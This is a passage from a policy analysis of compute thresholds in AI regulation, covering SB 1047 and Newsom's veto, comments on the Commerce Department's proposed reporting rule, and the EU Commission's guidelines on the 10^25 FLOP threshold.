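Anthropic had more influence on the final text than any other company that commented publicly. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill only if the legislature made a long list of changes. It accepted the starting threshold of 10^26 operations and $100 million, and considered safety protocols a reasonable burden for any company able to train such a model. Its main objection was that the state could punish a company for having the wrong protocol before any harm occurred, when nobody yet knew which precautions worked. It wanted companies to write and publish their own protocols, and to face liability if a poor one contributed to a catastrophe.

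| Anthropic's request in July | Final text |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but the Government Operations Agency took over some of its powers |
| Let the agency raise the compute threshold, not lower it | The agency could move it either way |
| Treat a fine-tuned model as new above $10 million or 10% of the original's cost, whichever is greater | More than $10 million and at least 3 × 10^25 operations |
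| Publish protocols instead of filing them with the state | Publish them and send a copy to the Attorney General |
| Limit penalties before harm occurs mainly to missing or dishonest protocols | Narrowed, but the Attorney General could still seek court orders over any violation |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents | 72 hours |
| Drop customer checks by cloud companies | Kept |

The request that the threshold only rise would have suited Anthropic, which expected its models to be above it. It would also have prevented the state from lowering the threshold to cover cheaper models with the same abilities. The legislature's refusal made little practical difference, because the $100 million condition had much the same effect.

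On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own proposal, and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain. It noted that the much-debated thresholds would affect large developers like itself while largely exempting smaller ones. It also blamed supporters for part of the opposition, saying they had been slow to take the bill's side effects seriously.

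The Senate first passed the bill 32 to 1. The Assembly then passed it 48 to 16, and the Senate agreed to the final version 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

### Newsom's veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe to act, and accepted that the state might need its own law if Congress did nothing. He objected to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He thought the main question was whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and computations or on "the system's actual risks". He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones SB 1047 covered, or more so, and that a law focused on large models could give the public "a false sense of security".

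The trade associations had made the same point about small models in May. The point has some merit, particularly for specialised biological models, but it supports adding rules for those models. The veto added no rules for small models and blocked the bill's rules for large ones. Newsom did not explain how the state could find dangerous small models without making universities and start-ups test theirs, a burden the threshold was meant to spare them.

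He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not the system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Where a system is used matters a great deal for harms such as biased hiring decisions or leaks of medical records, but much less for the harms that SB 1047 addressed. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon could do so through an ordinary chat window, whatever its developer meant it for. The newsletter thezvi made the related criticism that a state cannot enforce limits on use once people have a dangerous system.

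Newsom's best argument was his demand for evidence. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities, and the 10^26 figure was not based on one. Wiener argued that nobody could know how dangerous such large models were without testing them. That justifies making developers test and report, but it is a weaker basis for requiring yearly audits and shutdown controls, which applied to every covered model even if the tests found nothing. These requirements went beyond the light duties that Heim and Koessler thought compute alone could justify. The ban on release did fit their approach, because it depended on the risk a model posed and not on its size. Newsom also did not mention the yearly reset of the compute figures, which was meant to bring in new evidence.

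Senator Scott Wiener replied in a press release, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. He complained that the governor had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far, and called it "patently absurd" to suggest that the bill lacked an empirical basis. He added that he would have welcomed such criticism while there was still time to amend the text. The sponsors did not address the question of size and cost again. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called the veto a dangerous gamble with public safety, Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the technology industry's influence, and Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice promised to keep campaigning.

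Newsom turned to outside experts for new proposals, among them Fei-Fei Li, whom Fortune (2024) described as the group's leader and a vocal opponent of SB 1047. Their work contributed to SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 for relying on disclosure instead of SB 1047's "prescriptive technical mandates". SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, so Newsom evidently did not reject compute thresholds altogether, and the duties SB 1047 attached to the threshold had probably mattered more to him.

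## Comments on the Commerce Department's reporting rule, 2024–2025

In September 2024, while Governor Newsom was deciding whether to sign SB 1047, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule to make permanent the reporting required by President Biden's executive order. BIS had surveyed selected companies once, in January. The proposed rule would have required every American developer above the threshold to report quarterly. Bullock (2024) observed in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, that the proposal got little press coverage.

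The public had until 11 October 2024 to comment. Safety groups supported the rule, and most asked the bureau to collect more information. The main trade associations accepted mandatory reports but wanted fewer of them. A few groups rejected compute as the trigger or disputed the legal basis for the whole rule. The bureau never issued a final version, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind it on 20 January 2025.

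### What the bureau proposed

The notice in the Federal Register named two activities that a company would have to report if it was doing them or planned to within six months:

- conducting an AI training run of more than 10^26 operations;
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second, whose machines exchange data at more than 300 gigabits per second.

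The company would email the bureau by the next quarterly date (the 15th of January, April, July or October). The bureau would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. The company would have 14 days to correct incomplete answers and seven days to explain unclear ones. A company that stopped either activity would confirm this each quarter for seven quarters, after which its duty would end.

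The questions had to cover the subjects listed in the executive order, such as security measures and the results of red-team tests, but the bureau could add others. The rule applied to any American citizen, resident or organisation, including universities and the foreign branches of American companies, with no exemption for low revenue, but the bureau expected at most 15 companies to meet the thresholds.

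The proposal clarified that a multiplication and an addition done in one step counted as two operations, and that "training" included fine-tuning, which the order had left unclear. But the threshold applied to a training *run*, and the text did not specify whether a developer had to add its runs together. A company that used 8 × 10^25 operations in pre-training and 3 × 10^25 in later training could have argued that none of its runs exceeded the threshold, although the model's total was 1.1 × 10^26.

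### The cluster threshold and the missing biology threshold

The bureau changed the executive order's definition of a cluster. It raised the minimum speed of the links from 100 to 300 gigabits per second without explaining why, so a cluster linked at 200 would have counted under the order but not under the rule. It also dropped the order's condition that all the machines be in a single data centre, which made it harder to avoid reporting by spreading chips over several sites. Chipmakers often advertise the higher speed a chip reaches through "sparsity", or skipping multiplications by zero, and the rule excluded this gain. Like the order, the rule did not name a number format for measuring speed.

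A cluster at the threshold could train a reportable model very quickly if it ran at its theoretical peak:

10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 1,000,000 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

No cluster sustains its peak speed, so a real run would take about four weeks. The threshold therefore missed many smaller clusters that could train such a model in a few months. *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, accepted the order's definition but suggested in a footnote that 10^19 operations per second might be more appropriate. A cluster running at that peak speed would need 116 days.

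The 16,384 H100 chips on which Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B have a combined 16-bit peak of about 1.6 × 10^19 operations per second, which would fall well below the bureau's threshold but above Chaudhry's. At the speed Meta measured, they could perform 10^26 operations in about six months. A developer using such a cluster would still have had to report the training run itself. Chaudhry's lower cluster threshold would mainly have helped officials notice a developer that failed to report a run.

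The rule omitted the order's third threshold, 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The bureau said it would address those models in a separate survey. That made some sense, since their developers are often much smaller than the companies the rule was written for, and a cluster at the bureau's threshold could perform 10^23 operations in 17 minutes. But it left biological models, for which the order had set its lowest threshold, without a regular reporting duty.

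Encode Justice, the youth organisation that had co-sponsored SB 1047, objected in its *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* that the biology threshold left the meaning of "primarily" biological data unclear. If it meant more than half, a model trained on 100 units of data, 60 of them biological, would face the lower threshold, while a model trained on 200 units, 80 of them biological, would not, even though it had learned from more biological data. Encode Justice suggested specifying either a percentage or a fixed quantity of biological data. Only a fixed quantity would solve the problem in its example, though Encode Justice warned that better model designs could quickly make such a figure obsolete.

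### How often companies should report

Much of the disagreement was about timing. Suppose a company files its notice on 15 April, then decides the next day to train a model with 10^26 operations on 100,000 H100 chips and starts immediately. At the speed Meta achieved, the run ends 29 days later, in mid-May. The company does not have to report it until 15 July. If the bureau sends its questions that day, the answers are due on 14 August, three months after the model was finished.

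Few companies would start so large a training run on a day's notice, because they have to book the chips months ahead. Discoveries about what a model can do are a more realistic problem, since they can come at any time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that has warned about advanced AI since the early 2000s, pointed out in its *Request for Comments on the Proposed Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) that improvements made after pre-training can raise a model's abilities much faster than a new training run. MIRI wanted companies to report important unplanned developments promptly, and suggested a deadline of one business week for reporting a training run missing from the last notice.

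Other safety groups made similar requests. Chaudhry asked for a report within a week when a model showed dangerous abilities that its developer had not expected. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, proposed a five-day deadline for reporting major improvements with imminent consequences for national defence. Encode Justice preferred to let the bureau ask questions outside the quarterly schedule, in the two weeks before or after a large training run and the two weeks before a release. It cited a press report that a leading developer had given its safety staff nine days to test a model, released it, and then learned from further testing that the staff considered it unsafe. Encode Justice calculated that officials might not have heard of this for two and a half months under that schedule.

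Trade associations asked for a slower schedule. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) requested reports once or twice a year and 60 days to answer questions. SIIA's *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), from the software trade association that had opposed SB 1047, also proposed reports once or twice a year. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) recommended annual reports only. Anthropic asked for two reports a year and more time to respond, according to Bullock.

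| Commenter | Regular notices | Between notices |
|---|---|---|
| BIS proposal | Every three months | Nothing required |
| MIRI | Every three months | Prompt report of important unplanned developments |
| Chaudhry, Future of Life Institute | Every three months | Unexpected dangerous abilities, within a week |
| Palisade Research | Every three months | Major capability gains with imminent defence implications, within five days |
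| Encode Justice | Every three months | Answers to the bureau's questions around large runs and releases |
| Anthropic | Every six months | No request reported |
| CCIA, SIIA | Every six or 12 months | No request |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Every 12 months | No request |

In the example above, if notices went out every April and October and companies had 60 days to answer, officials would receive the details in mid-December, seven months after training ended. Annual notices would be worse, because each would still cover only the next six months. A company could plan, start and finish a run in the other half of the year and report it only afterwards, which would defeat the purpose of asking about plans.

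The safety groups and Anthropic disagreed less than it appears. MIRI considered quarterly notices appropriate but seems to have regarded notices every six months as the acceptable minimum. Two routine reports a year, with a short deadline for reporting unexpected developments, would have met MIRI's main concern and reduced the paperwork that companies complained about.

### How much work the reports would take

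The bureau estimated that all respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year complying with the rule. CCIA, SIIA and the Chamber each divided this by 15 companies to get about 333 hours per company, and each told the bureau that this figure was far too low. The Chamber said that one report would need contributions from the staff who run the computing hardware, build the models, test them, forecast customers' demand and give legal advice. The 333 hours is an average that assumes all 15 companies have to report, though the Chamber called it the bureau's maximum for each company. If only five had to report, the same total would come to 1,000 hours each.

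None of the three associations offered its own estimate. Even if the true figure were ten times the bureau's, it would be about 3,300 hours per company. That is less than two full-time employees, at a company able to spend around $70 million on computing power for a single model, by Heim and Koessler's estimate. Scarce technical experts would do some of the work, so it would cost more than the hours suggest, but it seems unlikely to slow a developer of this size. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that campaigned for AI safety laws, agreed with the bureau in its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) that compliance costs were minimal compared with the cost of developing large models or running clusters. SIIA's worry about start-ups also seems weak, since a start-up would owe a report only if it trained a model of that size or acquired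 a cluster of roughly 100,000 chips.

The associations made a stronger objection to repeated reporting. They asked whether a company would have to describe the same cluster in detail every quarter for as long as it ran. In its explanation of the rule, the bureau promised that a company with no changes could simply confirm this, but the regulation's text allowed the short confirmation only for companies with no reportable activities. CCIA wanted the rule to state that a company could confirm continued operation after its first full report, which would have saved work without depriving officials of any information.

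### Hearing from staff and outsiders

Under the proposal, the bureau would learn only what companies chose to put in their notices and answers. Several safety groups wanted it to have other sources. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, made this its main subject. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* gave four recommendations:

- create a voluntary way for individual employees and third parties to report to the bureau;
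- change the notification schedule to capture sudden breakthroughs, and request extra reports between the quarterly ones;
- bring together companies, outside experts and others to develop and refine the reporting standards;
- let the bureau share information critical to safety and security with other organisations, under clear criteria. It could label groups of reports for particular recipients, or, more ambitiously, become a clearing house that sorted reports before passing them on.

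Palisade Research wanted the employee channel to be anonymous and to protect its users from retaliation. Companies would have to tell their staff about it and confirm that confidentiality agreements did not forbid its use. Palisade also suggested that officials interview employees from several teams at each company every quarter. Chaudhry also supported a confidential channel, arguing that researchers are often the first to notice a dangerous ability and may disagree with how their employer describes it, even when nobody intends to mislead.

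These proposals addressed a weakness, because the bureau planned no routine inspections and a company that played down a bad test result was unlikely to be caught. An email address for employees would cost almost nothing, while quarterly interviews would take more of everyone's time and require officials who could understand the answers.

Chaudhry's other check was much more ambitious. The bureau would keep a register of large collections of advanced chips, based on reports from chipmakers, data centres and buyers. Cloud companies would verify the identity of American customers who used large amounts of computing power, as the department had already proposed for foreign ones. Within a year, chip sellers would have to confirm where chips were by measuring how long signals took to reach them and return. Chaudhry also proposed security features for chips subject to export controls, but acknowledged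 that the executive order might not give the bureau the power to require them.

A register would have let officials compare a developer's report with independent records of its hardware. It would also have expanded a survey of at most 15 companies into a system for monitoring much of the chip trade. Such a system would have needed a stronger justification than the reporting rule did, and probably its own law.

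### Which test results to report

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, had examined models from OpenAI and Anthropic before their release. Its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) focused on the rule's wording. The bureau's explanation mentioned the four kinds of test listed in the executive order, including tests for help with biological weapons, but the regulation itself required only the results of "relevant AI red-team testing". METR asked the bureau to name the four subjects in the regulation so that a company could not decide that its biological tests were irrelevant.

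METR also found a small drafting error in the proposal, which asked what companies had done "to improve performance on these red-team tests". In a test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon, a higher score is worse, so METR suggested replacing "performance" with "safety".

METR listed specific tests for the bureau to cover in its questions to companies. One was a study comparing how well people plan tasks related to biological weapons with and without a model's help. METR asked for details such as the participants' experience and whether the tested model had been trained not to refuse harmful requests. The training matters because a model that refuses most questions may look harmless in a test but become dangerous when someone removes its safeguards.

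Chaudhry wanted the raw data as well, because an average can hide large individual gains. In Chaudhry's example, 100 biologists test a model that makes them, on average, 10% better at obtaining and developing a weapon. Ten of them might have gained 20% and ten others nothing. Reporting only the average would conceal the ten who gained most, who are the ones that matter if a single attack could be catastrophic. Chaudhry also asked for anonymous profiles of the testers, showing their expertise and any financial ties to the developer.

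MIRI had the longest list of questions, covering new training methods, the use of AI to speed up a company's own AI research, internal forecasts of future abilities, and employees who had recently left with access to sensitive information. It also asked how companies and data centres would shut down a dangerous system. As an example of poor preparation, it cited a fire at a French data centre where cutting the electricity took three hours because there was no master switch. MIRI said it saw reporting as a step towards being able to halt dangerous AI development, a much larger aim than the survey of industrial capacity that the bureau described.

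SIIA argued that so much information might overwhelm the bureau, and that the bureau should ask only for what national security required. The short summary Palisade proposed, which non-experts could read, would have eased this problem, but the requests for raw data from every test would have made it worse. The bureau could have asked for METR's specific results first and for raw data only when a result was worrying.

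The January survey was never published, but SIIA's comment also gives some idea of what the bureau had already asked. SIIA suggested that future questions focus less on whether a company would "pause" development and more on whether it had the right safeguards. It noted that outside testers cannot usually decide whether a model is fit for release, and that many safeguards work partly in the model and partly in the application built on it. It also expected the benchmarks "collected to assess general performance" to become outdated. The bureau had apparently asked about all of these subjects, which go well beyond a count of chips and models.

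### Compute as the trigger

The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* made the main case against compute thresholds. The centre, part of a Washington think tank on technology policy, agreed that the government would benefit from information about the AI industry. But it argued, citing Hooker, that a model trained with a lot of compute might be harmless while a smaller, better one was dangerous. It wanted thresholds to be based on performance and to change as AI improved. It noted that the AI Safety Institute, also part of the Commerce Department, had already advised developers to judge risk by what a model can do.

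A performance threshold could not have covered planned training runs, which the bureau also wanted to know about. The centre's argument is stronger for finished models, because the bureau could have kept the 10^26 threshold for planned runs and added a performance test for models already in use. That would have covered some efficient models, but many more developers would have had to run the test to find out whether they had to report.

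The safety groups acknowledged that compute has limits as a measure of danger. MIRI called it imperfect but the best available, and listed reasons a model could be riskier than its training compute suggested, such as fine-tuning and the extra inference compute that OpenAI's o1 could use. The Center for AI Policy supported compute as an "interim and evolving threshold". Encode Justice wanted the bureau to modify or abandon fixed compute thresholds as soon as it had something better. It expected that within five years developers could match the best models of 2024 with a fraction of the operations.

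Nearly all commenters wanted the threshold revised regularly, though for opposite reasons. Encode Justice and Mozilla (2024) both proposed reviews every six months. Mozilla worried that an outdated threshold would gradually cover companies far from the frontier, which is an argument for raising it. MIRI expected that better algorithms might require a lower threshold.

CCIA and SIIA accepted the threshold and asked for a consistent way of counting compute towards it. Both recommended principles published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. Some standard was necessary because the bureau had defined a training run vaguely. But the Forum's members were among the companies most likely to have to report, so the bureau would have had reason to check what their method left out.

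### Open-source projects

Mozilla, which develops the open-source Firefox browser, asked whether an American programmer who contributes to an open AI project in their spare time would have to report if the project later crossed the threshold. The programmer may not know who started the project, where those people live or what they plan to do next, and has no control over it. Mozilla also wanted the bureau to define a "planned" activity, since a start-up might discuss a huge training run long before it had the money for one.

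The text did not clearly answer either question. But such a run needs tens of millions of dollars' worth of computing power, and the bureau could have placed the reporting duty solely on the organisation that supplies it. This would be harder if thousands of volunteers lent their own machines.

The Center for Data Innovation asked for adjusted reporting rules for open models. The bureau planned to ask who owned and possessed a model's weights and how the company protected them. The Center argued that these questions have no useful answer once a developer has published the weights, because anyone may hold a copy. Adjusted rules need not have exempted open models, since officials would still have wanted to know about the training run and the test results, ideally before publication.

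Mozilla also suggested that the bureau ask about training data and about tests for bias and other concrete harms, which could inform future policy on AI's effects on society. By contrast, according to Bullock, OpenAI asked the bureau to collect only standardised information relevant to national security, and to use it solely to ensure that safe and reliable AI remained available.

### Keeping the reports secret

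The proposed rule asked developers to submit their reports by ordinary email, which commenters on both sides thought unsafe. METR recommended end-to-end encryption, which prevents anyone between sender and recipient from reading a message. The Center for AI Policy suggested an encrypted file-sharing platform. SIIA warned against the common workaround of sending an encrypted attachment and then its password in a second email, because a hacker who got into the inbox would have both. It pointed to a secure government website that software companies already used for similar filings. The commenters' concern was reasonable, since one inbox would have held security details from most of the country's leading AI developers.

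CCIA and the Chamber also wanted the rule to exempt the reports from public records requests under the Freedom of Information Act, and SIIA asked whether it would. The Defense Production Act already barred the bureau from publishing the information in most cases, so an explicit exemption would have reassured companies but changed little.

Sharing information within the government was harder. A report on biological weapons is of little use if it stays with an export-control agency that has few biologists. IAPS wanted the bureau to pass such information on, and MIRI proposed three levels of secrecy. The most sensitive material, such as training methods that would help a rival, would have the strictest protection. Test results could go to selected agencies and trusted partners, and harmless general information could circulate more freely. Each extra recipient increases the risk of a leak, but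 MIRI's levels would have kept wider sharing from exposing the secrets a competitor or foreign government would most want to steal. The trade associations instead wanted the bureau to collect less information.

### The challenge to the bureau's authority

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian advocacy group, asked the bureau to withdraw the rule. It argued that the Defense Production Act was an emergency law from the Korean War, that AI was not an emergency, and that the government should cooperate with companies instead of imposing indefinite reporting duties.

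The "indefinite" reporting requirement was new. The bureau had long used the Act for surveys of one industry at one time, including a study of AI in 1994. Bullock conceded that the rule was different, because it would collect information continuously and the questions could change. But he found nothing in the Act that ruled out continuous surveys or limited its powers to increasing defence production, and he noted that presidents of both parties had used those powers for other purposes, such as supplying California with natural gas in the energy crisis of 2000–2001. Bullock has the better argument about the Act's wording, though he agreed that critics could reasonably call it bad policy for a president to build a permanent system on such a law.

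Officials' descriptions of the rule partly supported its critics. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), one senior official linked the rule to the bureau's history of defence surveys, while another described "a system to identify capabilities emerging at the frontier of AI research". The second description sounds more like supervision of a technology than a survey of suppliers. The law firm Winston & Strawn said the quarterly reports would also give the government notice of activities whose export to China it might want to restrict.

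A court would probably have considered the dispute only if a company required to report had sued. Bullock thought this unlikely, because none of the leading developers that commented had objected to mandatory reporting in principle. They had already promised to share similar information voluntarily, but under the rule the bureau could choose the questions. Under the Defense Production Act, a wilful refusal to answer can bring a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The threat of prison for executives matters more than the fine, which is trivial for such companies.

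### Why there was no final rule

The comment period ended 101 days before the change of president. In October, Bullock predicted that the bureau would soon adopt an amended version of the rule, and that the reporting duty would last unless the next administration scrapped it. Donald Trump won the election on 5 November, and the bureau issued no final rule before his inauguration on 20 January 2025. He revoked the executive order that day. Three days later, he issued a new order directing officials to review everything done under the old one and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his policy of removing barriers to AI development.

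The bureau never made the proposed rule final, so no company had to file quarterly notices under it. The bureau also never had to answer the comments, so nobody knows which ones it would have accepted. Formally withdrawing the proposal would not have changed developers' obligations. Because the proposal was based on the revoked order, a later administration that wanted the same reports would need a new instruction or a new justification.

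The rule was vulnerable to this outcome because it depended on an executive order, which a new president can cancel. The objections in the docket do not explain the outcome, since the trade associations had asked for a lighter rule rather than its withdrawal, and the bureau could have met most of their requests by changing a few deadlines and definitions. In its comment of 8 October, the Center for AI Policy urged Congress to authorise the reporting requirements explicitly, which would have prevented a president from cancelling them by executive order. Congress had not done so when Trump took office.

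## The EU threshold in application, 2025–2026

On 22 April 2025, three months after President Trump revoked the American reporting order, the European Commission opened a consultation on how to interpret the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which would begin on 2 August. The Act itself sets the threshold of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk, so guidelines could not change it. But the Act left other questions open, including how much compute makes a model general-purpose and who must report a model that a second company has trained further.

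The AI Office, the European Commission department that supervises these models, gave provisional answers in *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025). The Commission issued the final guidelines on 18 July, 15 days before the duties began. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

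| Question | Draft, April 2025 | Final guidelines, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| When is a model general-purpose? | Presumed above 10^22 FLOP if it generates text or images | Likely above 10^23 FLOP if it generates text or speech, or makes images or video from text |
| When does a company that modifies a model become its provider? | Above a third of the legal threshold: about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, or 3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk | Above a third of the compute used to train the original model |
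| What if the original and the modification together exceed 10^25? | The modifier takes on the systemic-risk duties | No separate rule |
| Can a developer's own later training create a new model? | Yes, above a third of the legal threshold | No |
| What must a developer estimate before training? | Pre-training compute | Total training compute |
| How accurate must the estimate be? | Approximations are valid if they change the result by less than 5% | Within 30% |

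### The test for a general-purpose model

One of the four models behind the draft's figure of 10^22 had 1.1 billion parameters and 3 trillion training tokens, so training it took about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The draft would have presumed this model was general-purpose. Under the final figure of 10^23 it probably isn't, so its developer would not have even the basic documentation and copyright duties.

The 10^23 FLOP figure is only a first test. The rules cover a model trained with less compute if it can competently do many different things, but not a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech, play chess or forecast the weather. The final text removed an example in which a model that only writes code could avoid the label.

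Developers count compute differently for the two thresholds. For the 10^23 FLOP threshold, they count only computation that directly adjusts the model's parameters, while for the 10^25 FLOP threshold they must also count other computation that improved the model, such as generating training data that isn't publicly accessible. A developer that uses 9 × 10^22 FLOP for training and 3 × 10^22 FLOP for generating data therefore stays below the lower threshold, even though the total is 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

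The change in what developers must estimate means that some must notify the Commission earlier. Suppose a company plans to use 9 × 10^24 FLOP in pre-training and 2 × 10^24 in later stages. Under the draft guidelines, its estimate before training would have been below 10^25, and it would have notified the Commission only once it knew that the later stages would take the total over that threshold. Under the final guidelines, it must add the two figures at the start and notify the Commission within two weeks.

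### When a second company becomes the provider

The AI Act's duties fall on a model's "provider", usually the company that developed it and put it on the market. The Commission thought that a company modifying another company's model should become the provider of the modified version only if it significantly changed the model's abilities or risks. Its practical indicator of such a change is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

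The law firm Orrick describes the draft and final tests as the same, but the draft used a third of the legal threshold. For Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the draft test would have applied above about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, while the final test applies above about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

The Commission's reason for the change follows from the formula for training compute. If a company trains the whole of a dense model further, the number of parameters cancels out:

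(6 × parameters × new tokens) ÷ (6 × parameters × original tokens) = new tokens ÷ original tokens

A company then meets the test if it has trained the model on more than a third as much data as the original developer did, however large the model is. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third would be about 5.2 trillion tokens. A fixed threshold would be easier to reach with a large model than with a small one, because training a large model uses more compute per token.

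A tiny amount of further training can change a model's behaviour, as California's legislators heard during the debate on SB 1047, so data quantity is a poor guide to some of the most important changes. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications currently meet its test and described the test as forward-looking. The test is only indicative, so officials could still argue that a smaller modification had significantly changed a model's risks.

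SB 1047 had moved in the opposite direction, from a percentage to a fixed amount. The Commission kept a relative test but added a fallback for companies that cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute. They use a third of the legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. Oddly, this gives them a much lower limit when they modify the largest models. If a model took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train, a company that knows this can use up to 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to modify it before becoming a provider, about 46 times the fallback limit.

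A company that passes the test by modifying a general-purpose model without systemic risk has to document only its changes. If the original model posed systemic risk, the company must notify the Commission and take on all the risk duties for the modified model.

The final text also dropped the draft's rule for models that cross 10^25 FLOP in two steps, which the AI Office had proposed because nobody would otherwise have assessed such models for systemic risks. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, but neither company has to notify the Commission. The first company's own model never crossed the threshold, and the second company isn't the provider because it used less than a third of the original compute. If the second company had used 4 × 10^24, it would have become the provider and would probably have had to notify, because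 the guidelines count the compute that went into any existing parameters a developer builds on.

### The request to raise the threshold to 10^26

*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an unsigned paper in the German Bundestag's public register of lobbyists, opposed that two-step rule. It argued that a small company that made a trivial change to a model just below the threshold could become responsible for systemic risks, and so might avoid making minor safety improvements. The objection was fair, but a minimum size for the modification would have addressed it without leaving the gap.

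The paper's larger request was for the Commission to raise the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, ideally before 2 August 2025. It argued that the existing figure was too blunt and would cover less capable models than lawmakers had intended. The paper does not identify its author. Its other requests concern companies that host models on their own platforms and developers that modify their own models, which suggests the author has an interest in both businesses.

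The paper called compute the most suitable of the available quantitative measures, ahead of the quantity of training data or the money invested, but argued that developers should also have the option of a test based on capabilities. It also argued that the Commission should stop counting the compute used to generate synthetic data, because a developer rarely uses a whole synthetic dataset and can't isolate the compute behind the part it keeps. The Commission kept most of this compute in the total, including compute spent on discarded outputs, so developers at least don't have to isolate the part they used.

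The timetable alone made the main request unrealistic. Parliament and the Council have three months to object if the Commission changes the figure, but the consultation closed on 22 May, 72 days before the duties began. Even a change adopted the next day would have come too late unless both institutions had agreed early not to object.

### How many models exceed 10^25

The paper was right that the threshold had come to cover many more models. In December 2023, The Future Society counted two, one of them unconfirmed. Epoch AI has since identified 33 publicly disclosed models, from about a dozen developers, that it estimates used at least 10^25 FLOP. The newest entries on its list date from around mid-2025, so the number in late 2026 is almost certainly higher. Epoch AI counts a model and its later variants once, much as the Commission does when the same developer makes them.

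Mistral, the French company whose government had resisted binding rules in 2023, is among those developers. Epoch AI estimates Mistral Large at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and Mistral Large 2 at 2.1 × 10^25. CCIA Europe had warned that European companies would face the heavier duties as they grew, and this has probably happened to Mistral.

Epoch AI rates only nine of these 33 estimates as high-precision. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI often infers compute from test scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it already knew, the results were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it. Epoch AI lists another 22 models that are probably below 10^25 but might not be.

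A threshold of 10^26 would have removed nearly all of the 33 models. Epoch AI gives figures for 25 of them, and of those only xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (a speculative 1.5 × 10^26) exceed 10^26. The change would therefore have freed most developers of large models from reporting just as the duty began, before officials had learned anything from their notices.

Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would also have been a temporary remedy, since the Commission would have faced roughly the same number of models again in about a year and a half. In a separate projection, Epoch AI expected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. If the threshold stays at 10^25, it will cover between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028, according to the GovAI forecast *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*.

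### What researchers proposed

The Commission's Joint Research Centre commissioned a study of the threshold from outside experts. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed reviewing the figure at regular intervals, with regulators and expert groups assessing it between reviews. They also examined how officials could verify the training runs that developers declare and detect those they don't. Lennart Heim, one of the four authors, had defended compute thresholds as a first filter the year before. The study is part of the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* and carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the Commission's position.

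Other studies in the series explored measures to use alongside compute, including a proposal for identifying high-impact capabilities and a framework for judging modified models by changes in their behaviour, according to the European Commission (2025). The framework would address the main weakness of the one-third rule, since removing safeguards changes what a model does but takes very little compute. CADE Project's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a further study, which proposed measuring how many people use a model. Reach could help the Commission decide whether to add a popular model below 10^25 to the top tier, but nobody can measure it before release, so it couldn't replace compute as the trigger for an early notice.

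ICFG, a think tank, wanted to add a stricter tier above the existing ones for models with "severe systemic risk". This would answer the complaint that the same duties apply to models with very different abilities, while still requiring developers of less advanced models to report.

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), whose corresponding author was Jonas Schuett of GovAI, asked experts how far they agreed with 98 statements and also consulted the public. Participants generally agreed that several groups should help set thresholds and that different types of threshold should serve different purposes. They were divided over what role training compute should play and how many thresholds there should be.

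### A fixed number and a moving standard

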